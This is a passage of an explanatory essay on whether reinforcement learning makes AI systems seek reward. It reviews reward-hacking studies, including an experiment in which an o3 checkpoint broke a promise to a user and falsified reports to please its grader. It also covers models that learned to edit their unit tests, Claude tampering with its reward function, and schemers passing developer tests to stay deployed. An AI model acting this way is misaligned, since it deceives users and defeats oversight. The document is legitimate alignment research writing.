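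Part of the dispute is about words. A commenter on Turner's original essay proposed dropping the phrase "the agent's optimization target" and asking separately about the target of the learning algorithm and the target of the policy it produces. For REINFORCE the answer about the algorithm is clear. Averaged over the actions the policy might take in a situation, its step is in the direction that raises expected reward:

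E[R ∇θ log πθ(a | s)] = ∇θ E[R]

The algorithm therefore moves the policy towards higher reward, even though each update only makes an action more or less likely. Turner's title is wrong about the algorithm's target but may be right about the policy's. The same commenter raised the harder problem that, if everyone agrees a capable policy will learn to value reward as a means, it is plausible that some policies will come to value it as an end, because the line between the two is blurred even in people.

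### Gaming the test and wanting the reward

Language models have since become notorious for *reward hacking*, and people have asked Turner whether this refutes him. He answers that the term covers two behaviours. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies the literal scoring rule in a way its designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected test outputs into a program instead of making it work. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay did not rule out.

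The distinction is sound but hard to apply to a given case. A model may hard-code a test's expected outputs because it has a narrow habit of doing so, because it wants tests to pass, or because it wants whatever the grader will reward. Its stated reasoning may not show which. Turner notes that when a model writes that it should do X "to get higher reward", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

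Turner has also withdrawn an argument he made in 2022, that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system sought it early in training, when it would not yet know that reward existed. The argument makes sense for an animal, or for a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can occur to it from the first episode, and training can then strengthen them. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He also mentions that models may have learned from their training text that smart AIs seek reward, and may come to act that way themselves. Finally, making a model prioritize whatever one chooses, including reward, looks easier to him than it did before.

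He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has made two predictions that evidence could refute. A published result would refute the first if it met three conditions:

- When offered a clear choice, the system prefers a higher reward signal without the task done to the task done without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
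- The preference came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximize reward.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Refuting the second prediction would also require evidence that the system had not simply copied a stereotype. Researchers could replicate the result in a model trained on no text about AI, show that the result persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AI are removed, or show by credible analysis that reinforcement learning dynamics alone produced it.

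The third condition makes the first prediction harder to refute than Turner's original claim. An agent could choose reward over the task every time by doing whatever the grader rewards, without ever tampering with the reward signal. That agent would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but it would not refute the prediction.

For evidence on tampering, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude, the company's model, gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Claude may still have wanted reward in the other trials, but missed the opportunity to tamper or avoided an edit that people would notice. Turner acknowledges that the experiment did not test kinds of reward optimization that involve no tampering.

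### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues came much closer to testing these other kinds in a 2026 experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. This is close to metric pursuit, the kind that the depot's current-rule team illustrated. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

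The team trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that stated as fact a false claim about what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on the claim, so the model could not just imitate an example. Describing the grader's preferences in a prompt would not have been enough, because models may disbelieve the description, or recognise it as a test and do what they think the testers hope to see.

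A first version of the method failed. When documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a feature f while, say, users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with the feature, the measure is

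Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

A positive Δ means the model's behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference and away from the other party's. Δ is measured in log odds, which keeps it usable when a model already shows the feature almost always or almost never.

The features were mostly trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. These were sensible choices because neither style does the task better, and the model is very unlikely to have learned to follow the grader's taste in quotation marks before it acquired the belief. To check the method, the team trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in almost every comparison, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three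 of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves the check imperfect.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints (saved versions from different stages) of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while the balance between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. A general increase in willingness to act on the documents would have changed both. The rise was clear on short programming problems and uncertain on some longer ones.

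Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the published rates.

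| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, where it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. In one of the promise-breaking runs, the model recalled that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise without telling the user.

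When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, the late checkpoint mostly gave up the task. This resembles the choice in Turner's definition, where a model prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest model would also keep its promise. The documents seem to have made honesty more salient in general too, since the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set than before. Stronger evidence comes from the difference between the two conditions and from the results on coding style, where no moral reason favours either option.

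The method can also detect the effects of training that rewards cheating. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the files containing their unit tests. When Højmark and colleagues changed the grader's supposed preference about one style feature on short problems, the share of outputs that followed the grader shifted by 86 percentage points in the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the tests these models had learned to edit, so a habit of editing test files would not explain the larger shifts. Training on one way of cheating had apparently made both models more responsive to the grader in general, though only slightly for Kimi.

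*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025), reports a related result. According to Højmark and colleagues, it found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *Inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to fit what the reward favours, partly prevented this spread. Learning to game tests can therefore change how a model behaves outside tests. But misbehaviour can spread without a desire for reward also spreading, so the change in how the model responds to its grader is better evidence of reward-seeking.

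Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for environments that are easier and harder to hack, and that it increasingly reasons about graders without writing this reasoning down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This would be hard to explain if the model merely had good habits and happened to know what a grader is.

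The late o3 checkpoints do pursue their metric on the tested tasks, but these results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The document training may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. And the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim. The results don't contradict Turner's first prediction, since the models in these tests did not have to interfere with the reward signal. But his broader expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive looks less likely to hold for models of this kind.

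### Motives that keep themselves in the model

If many motives earn the same reward, why would training favour an interest in the grader? Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way of comparing the candidates. They treat a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that influence its actions, and ask how far the actions a pattern recommends would cause that same pattern to keep its influence. One rough way to measure influence in a context c is to remove the pattern and see how much the model's choices change:

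influence = KL( π without the pattern, given c ‖ π, given c )

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A pattern gains influence when removing it would make a bigger difference than before.

In this framework, a *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions it represents as leading to some result X. The term is deliberately broad, and X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. Any behaviour can be described with enough narrow motivations, so attributing a motivation to a model, like attributing a behavioural objective, is not evidence that the model runs a search internally.

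The authors consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from a reward model. Its actions affect the tests and the rating, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the agent. Influence in use then has effects of its own, such as power over what happens next. Motives aimed at very different points along this chain can earn the maximum reward:

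- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in use, or at something that closely causes it. A reward-seeker is one example.
- *Schemers* aim at something further along, such as long-term power, and seek high reward because it keeps them in place.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and flattering the rater in another, which together earn as much as reward-seeking would.

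The motive developers intend often earns less reward than any of these motives. If a test contains an error, an agent that wants correct code loses reward by writing it. Someone who sees a model game the faulty test still can't tell which motive led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider that training might leave the intended motive alone but teach the model the false belief that developers want it to satisfy faulty tests. Such a model would stop gaming them once someone convinced it otherwise, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if the reward changed.

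Knowing which motives earn the most reward is not enough to predict which one a model will have. The paper compares the problem to Bayesian inference, where the result depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. Pretraining makes some patterns much more available than others, and many models finish training without ever trying a hack that would have earned reward. Shorter reasoning may favour narrow habits, because they don't require working out what the grader rewards. General motives have the advantage of working in new environments, where the model has no suitable habit yet.

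An example with invented numbers shows how reward-seeking can overtake habits specific to each environment. Suppose the right habit for each environment starts with a weight of 0.5, reward-seeking starts at 0.01, and one round of training in each environment multiplies the weight of whatever helped by 1.5. Each habit gains only in its own environment and ends at 0.75. Reward-seeking gains in all of them, so it reaches about 0.08 after five environments and 33 after twenty. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a more careful toy model and finds that more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely. A commenter on that post notes that the argument depends on whether what a model learns about reward in one environment transfers to the next. In Hubinger and colleagues' bit-counting model, varied surroundings also favoured general methods, but that model compared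 search with fixed policies, and a model can seek reward without much search.

Developers' own tests also affect which motives are selected. Developers can offer a model high reward for something harmful and see whether it accepts. A model that simply seeks reward will accept, and the developers can then retrain it. A model that aims to stay in use has reason to decline. These tests can therefore remove the first kind of model and leave the second, unless developers have other ways to detect it.

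The framework works least well when accidents early in training shape everything the model learns later. If training penalizes a model's first clumsy attempts at a hack, the model may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), points out a larger omission: a model may revise its aims by reflecting on them, and this might turn out to be the main influence on what it pursues.

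In a group, selection can act on shared memory as well as on weights. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and write. A note that leads copies to preserve it and act on it will spread through the store, whether or not the behaviour it encourages would have earned reward in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that such cultural processes will shape AI motives more strongly once agents can stay coherent over long contexts, where their errors now tend to accumulate rather than get corrected.

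## Game-playing networks that plan ahead

The experiments on language models inferred what a model pursues mostly from its behaviour. Small networks that play games allow a more direct check, because researchers can look for a plan inside the network and then alter that plan. The most closely studied one plays a puzzle game called Sokoban, and it provides the best evidence that an outer process can produce an inner optimizer.

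In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push one box at a time but never pull, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network earns 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off one, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 per step in one research team's version and 0.1 in another's. With the larger penalty, a 30-step solution earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

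Guez and colleagues introduced the network's architecture, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. It has three layers of memory, each laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and it carries its memory over to the next move. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and no model of what happens when the player pushes a box. The training was also model-free, so if the network plans, it learned to do so from reward.

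### Reading and editing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind for 250 million moves. It then solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. They tried to read two facts about each square from the network's memory: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The board does not show either fact, because both depend on what the network does later.

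They used *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers. For each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), a probe computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of numbers that the network holds for a square and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The smallest probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square and has only 160 weights, so it can hardly be working out the plan itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the board instead of the memory. Probes that read a 3-by-3 patch of memory predicted the four push directions with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.92 to 0.94. Probes that read the same patch of the board scored about 0.4.

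A successful probe shows that the memory contains the information, but the network might not use it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the memory by adding a probe's weights to it:

g ← g + w_k

This raises the score for answer k by |w_k|², so that the memory indicates, for example, that a box will go left from this square. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. The edits marked the short route as unused and pointed the first step along the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size that used random weights.

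| Layer edited | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand, which made steering easy. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a standard set of difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if it was enough for an edit towards any one of the three other directions to work. Editing the player's planned direction worked much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. This gap is partly expected, because the player's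 own route only matters when the player is not pushing a box.

Many of the edits that failed would have stranded a box against a wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. They suspect that changing one square left contradictory information in the squares around it. Either way, a stored sequence of moves would not recover like this. Similarly, when Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the network formed a new route around it. The depot's stored-rule team passed the same kind of test when the belts crossed.

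Extra time to compute also helps the network. Researchers can provide it by holding the player still at the start of a level. Bush and colleagues made levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor, with another box and target at its far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two extra steps to do so for 10 squares and three for 14. A delay would not improve a habit of pushing the nearest box, but a search spreading back from the far end would need more time to reach the entrance of a longer corridor. On ordinary levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues also found that their network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage of training when its plans became readable.

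### From holding a plan to searching for one

A network could hold a plan and improve it without comparing alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They concluded this because they found no stored value for each plan, and because the extra time the network needed on a level did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine.

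A year later, an overlapping team reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which traced how the network builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and the team could read routes from 59 of them without a probe. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried from one move to the next reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

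The network starts short route segments at the boxes and targets. Its weights extend each segment square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until two segments meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a blocked segment, erasing it so that another route can grow. If two routes would send a box in different directions, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

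The team checked this account by interfering with each step. In one level, a growing route ran into a wall, and the network backtracked and found another route. When they made the wall's negative number positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections through which competing routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, had the same main components.

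Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network searches at run time, because it builds alternative routes, discards the ones that fail and selects among the rest. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicit representation of the objective, and the network has no separate component that scores finished plans. The criteria for a better route are spread across the rules for where routes start, what erases them and which one is selected. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

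A DRC network is unusually well suited to Sokoban because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of similar planning in a more ordinary network that has no memory between moves. They then trained a DRC network on a small version of Pac-Man. Its plans were harder to identify there, and seemed to lead towards whichever pill or edible ghost the player was pursuing.

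Earlier evidence came from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Nobody had trained this network to demonstrate planning. Using puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead, they found that the network represents later moves of the solution. When they replaced activations on the squares where those moves would land, the network's choice of next move changed unusually strongly. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

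Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to see whether look-ahead fails there or something overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. So evidence that a network searches internally doesn't establish that the search controls its moves.

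### What the plan aims at

Putting boxes on targets earns reward in every Sokoban level, so most of these results fit both a network pursuing reward and one pursuing boxes on targets. Either network would go around new walls and benefit from extra time. Either could also handle levels with five or six boxes, as the network of Bush and colleagues did after training on levels with four.

The network receives the board as input but never the reward, so if someone reversed the rewards after training, the frozen network would play the same way. Like the stored-rule team, it can only pursue an objective that training built into it. That objective could still be a prediction of reward, because the network has a second output that estimates future reward, and the training algorithm uses that estimate.

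Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) came closest to separating these aims. They gave a box two routes to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and set the network's starting memory so that each route was two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, even though the six extra squares would reduce its reward by at least 0.6, at 0.1 per step. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route. Its search therefore favours routes that are nearly complete, whatever their length. In normal play, the network usually takes short routes only because its search completes them first. The team also suspects that the network estimates future reward by counting the squares in its planned routes. If so, it bases its reward estimate on its plan rather than choosing the plan based on estimated reward.

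Bush and colleagues trained a network whose behaviour fits this account. When they removed a wall during a level to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of their five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. They suggest that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching. They also tested it on boards with no player, where nothing could move and no reward was possible. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some of these levels the plan later disappeared for reasons they could not explain. An aim of connecting boxes to targets explains this planning more simply than an aim of earning reward. The test isn't conclusive, though, because a network relying on predicted reward might predict wrongly on boards so unlike its training levels.

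One habit does look like deliberately giving up reward for a better plan. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues showed in 2024 that the plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and that forcing the player to wait for six steps eliminates about 75% of the early circles. They then trained new networks that could choose to wait, with penalties from 0.05 to 0.1 per waiting step. The smaller the penalty, the more these networks waited instead of circling. But each penalty required its own training run, so the training responded to the penalty. This resembles rerunning the search for the depot's lookup team, and it doesn't show that any finished network weighs the penalty for a step.

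A stronger test would use levels where covering a certain target lowers the total reward and a sign on the board indicates this. None of these Sokoban studies reports such a test.

Researchers had already separated reward from a competing aim in a simpler game, CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still went to the end of the level and missed the coin. The agents had kept their skill at the game but no longer used it to earn reward, much like the agent that walks to red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

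More varied training reduces the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over just the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent also went for the coin after it continued learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there.

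The original CoinRun agents may not have planned to reach the end of the level. A habit of moving right and avoiding danger would produce the same play, and the experiments did not test for a search inside the network. CoinRun therefore shows a large gap between the agents' skill and the reward they earned, but it does not show an inner optimizer. The Sokoban work does show a search, but the only clear difference between the search's aim and the reward is that the search gives no weight to the length of a route, which is harmless.

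### Looking for a plan held by a team

These results all concern one network controlling one player. Similar evidence for a group would be a plan spread over several agents that researchers could read and edit. Suppose two players share a Sokoban level, each with its own network, and an outer process has trained both networks on the players' joint reward. Researchers could train a probe to predict from both networks' memories which player will push which box. If it does much better than a probe that reads either memory alone, the plan is at least partly spread over the two networks. If one memory is enough, that network has a complete plan of its own, including a model of what its teammate will do.

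Researchers could then edit the first player's memory so that it plans to take the second player's box. If the players share a plan, the second player should switch to the remaining box. This switch would be evidence of a shared plan only if it happened before the first player visibly changed course, for instance after a message between the two. A later switch might only be a reaction to what the second player saw.

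Being able to read and edit a group's plan would still not show that the group searches, because an observer could do the same with the sorter's messages in the depot's lookup team, which does no searching. Researchers would also need to see the group form alternative plans and reject some of them, as the Sokoban network does when a route hits a wall. If the group does search, extra rounds of messages before anyone moves should improve the joint plan, especially in levels that require looking further ahead. To find the plan's aim, researchers would need levels in which the joint reward conflicts with other possible aims, such as increasing each player's own count of boxes.

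A brief search found no published study from 2025 or 2026 that probes jointly trained agents for a team plan in this way, but it could easily have missed one. Related work builds plans or models of other agents into the system. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), each agent has a module that simulates the agent's next steps and compresses them into a message for its teammates. Finding a plan in such a message would confirm that the module works, but not that training can produce a shared plan without such a module.

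In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) likewise trained an agent to model its opponents' intentions. Earlier methods represented an intention by one quantity chosen in advance, such as the opponent's next action or a future state of the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues found that which quantity is useful depends on the task and the environment. Anyone probing a team would face the same difficulty. When Bush and colleagues probed their Sokoban network for the action it would take a given number of steps later, the probes did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network organizes its plan by squares and not by time, so researchers who had tried only that probe could have concluded that it had no plan.

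## Agent workflows found by automated search

Researchers had to probe and edit the Sokoban network's memory to find out what it aimed at. A workflow is much easier to inspect because it is an ordinary program, often less than a page of Python. The language models it calls are as opaque as any other neural network, but anyone can read the code around them and see whether it contains a score or compares options. Two search systems from 2024 are good examples because their creators published some of the programs the searches produced.

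### How AFlow searches

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, describe each language-model call in a workflow by its model, prompt, output format and temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For a task T and an evaluation function G, AFlow looks for the workflow

W* = argmax G(W, T), over all W in S,

where S is the set of possible workflows and argmax picks out the W for which G is highest. G is the metric. On a set of maths problems, for example, it is the share of problems that the workflow solves.

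No search could try every program in S, so Zhang and colleagues fix the model, the temperature and the output format, and vary only the prompts and the code. The search doesn't change the model's weights, and the workflow doesn't edit itself. They also supply *operators*, ready-made routines for common jobs: generating an answer, formatting it, reviewing and revising it, choosing among several answers (Ensemble), running code on test cases (Test), and writing and executing a Python program (Programmer). A Custom operator just calls the model with whatever prompt the search writes.

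Zhang and colleagues split each dataset at random into a validation set (20%) and a test set (80%). Only the validation problems guide the search, so the test score measures how well the resulting workflow does on problems that weren't used to select it. They also run a nearly blank starting workflow five times on the validation problems and keep the problems on which its score varies most.

The search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Every point in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow, and each round adds another one. In the *selection* step, AFlow picks a workflow to modify from among the best few and the starting one. It picks workflow i, whose score is s_i, with probability

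P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates and s_max is the best score among them. A share λ of the probability is split equally among the candidates, so weak ones can still be picked, and α controls how strongly the rest favours high scores. The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, while the appendix swaps the two values. In a run on MATH, a set of hard maths problems, the starting workflow scored 48.7% and three later ones scored 53.1%, 53.8% and 55.1%. With the main text's values and scores in percentage points, AFlow would pick these four with probabilities of 8%, 22%, 27% and 43%. If the formula used fractions such as 0.487, which is how the paper logs its scores, all four probabilities would be close to 25%, so the scores would hardly affect the choice.

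In *expansion*, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in these experiments) receives the selected workflow, a list of earlier changes to it with their results, and logs of wrong answers next to the expected ones. It writes one modification, such as an extra operator or a reworded prompt. In *evaluation*, AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation problems and averages the scores. In *backpropagation*, it stores the change and its result with the parent workflow, so that the model receives them if it modifies that parent again. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

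The workflows found by the search, run with GPT-4o-mini, averaged 80.3% on the test problems of six benchmarks in question answering, coding and maths. A single direct call to the model averaged 72.8%, and the best hand-designed method averaged 76.0%.

### An archive of agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a simpler loop called Meta Agent Search. A *meta agent*, GPT-4 in this paper, writes other agents as Python functions. (The paper uses "agent" for a whole workflow, however many model calls it makes.) An archive starts with several hand-designed agents and their scores. In each iteration, the meta agent reads the archive, proposes a new design, writes the code and reviews its proposal twice. The system then runs the new agent on validation questions, gives the meta agent up to five attempts to fix errors, and adds the agent to the archive with its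 score.

The archive keeps every agent that runs, including poor ones. The meta agent is instructed to maximize the performance metric by proposing "interestingly new" agents, so it searches for novelty as well as a high score. Selection happens when the meta agent selects which earlier designs to build on, and again when the researchers pick the best agents at the end.

Hu and colleagues describe one run in detail, on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers used 20 easy puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, all with grids of at most 5 by 5 squares. The agents had to write a program that carries out the rule. To save money, the researchers ran the agents on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one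 that designed them.

The search ran for 25 iterations. The agent from iteration 3 had the model write several answers, then refined them and combined the best. Later designs often reused this pattern. Iteration 5 added feedback from diverse sources, iteration 11 added experts on particular traits such as efficiency and simplicity, and iteration 12 added simulated human feedback. None of these three ideas scored well at first, but the best agent of the run combined them.

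That agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles (about 8), compared with 8.0% (about 5) for the best hand-designed agent. The confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues also picked their top agents by test accuracy, which favours agents that scored well by chance.

### Two discovered programs, line by line

AFlow found its best workflow for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, in round 14. The program receives a problem and the name of the function to write, and then does the following:

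1. It creates an empty list of solutions.
2. It calls the model three times to write a solution, and adds each one to the list.
3. It shows the model all three solutions, labelled with letters, and takes the one the model picks.
4. It passes that solution to the Test operator, which runs it on a test case. If the code fails, the model sees the error and rewrites the code, up to three times.
5. If the code passes, the program returns it.
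6. If not, the program calls the model once more to fix the code and returns the result untested.

The program also returns the money spent on model calls but doesn't use this figure in any decision. In step 6, the model is supposed to analyse an error, but the "Error" slot in the prompt mistakenly contains the last version of the code instead of an error message. The workflow still scored 83.4%, compared with 71.8% for a direct call. Because the search selected programs by score, it could keep a high-scoring program that contained a faulty line.

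The best ARC agent is longer:

1. It calls GPT-3.5 five times to write a program for the puzzle, runs each program on the puzzle's examples, and keeps those that get at least one example right.
2. For each program it kept, it calls the model for "human-like" feedback on common mistakes and good practice.
3. It calls the model three more times, as an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert, for further comments.
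4. It joins all this feedback with the results from the examples, splits the text into words and removes duplicates. The model then refines the program using these words, and the new version replaces the old one if it gets at least one example right. This happens three times.
5. It ranks the programs by how many examples they got right and takes the top three.
6. It shows these three to the model, has it write a final program, applies that program to the test grid and returns the result.

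According to a comment in the code, this step removes duplicates to avoid redundancy. But it turns the feedback into an unordered set of words, so "replace the loop with a list" and "replace the list with a loop" become identical. In step 4, a version that gets one example right can also replace a version that got all of them right. The agent never runs its final program on the examples, though it easily could.

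### What the search left behind

Neither program contains G or the argmax. Each one receives a single problem and returns a single answer, with no information about its average score or about other workflows. G exists in the search, where AFlow computes it and the meta agent is instructed to raise it. If the benchmarks gave points for wrong answers instead of right ones, both searches would start to favour different programs, but the finished programs would mostly run as before, like the depot's lookup team.

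However, the workflows' code does reflect the metric. HotpotQA is a question-answering benchmark that scores answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. AFlow's best workflow for it ends with a call that shortens the answer to a name or short phrase. In the MATH run, the optimizing model added an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Zhang and colleagues note that it derived this from the feedback without seeing the scoring rules. Both are clear examples of selected heuristics. Each workflow contains the rule without the reason for it, so the HotpotQA workflow gives a short phrase even to a user who would have liked an explanation.

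A search that changes only prompts and code doesn't create a tendency in a workflow's models to follow their grader, though they may already have learned it in training. Højmark and colleagues' tests found this tendency in o3.

### Parts that may do nothing

The experts in the ARC agent comment on efficiency, readability and simplicity, but the score depends only on whether the output grid is correct. Davis, who discusses the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, asks whether these experts help. He would bet that their opinions on efficiency and readability don't matter, though a simpler program might be less likely to overfit the examples. He would like to see an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces the experts one at a time. He guesses that GPT-4 proposed them because its training as a coding assistant had rewarded such practices.

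If he is right, not everything in a selected program is there because it helped. The variation among hens in Muir's breeding experiment did not depend on anyone's ideas about good hens, but in these searches a language model proposes the variations, and it proposes some kinds more often than others. A part can end up in the winning program because the model tends to propose it and it did no harm. The scrambled feedback makes it even less likely that the experts' advice matters. The experts' step may still help by giving the model three more attempts, each with a different prompt, so a good ablation would also replace the comments with random words.

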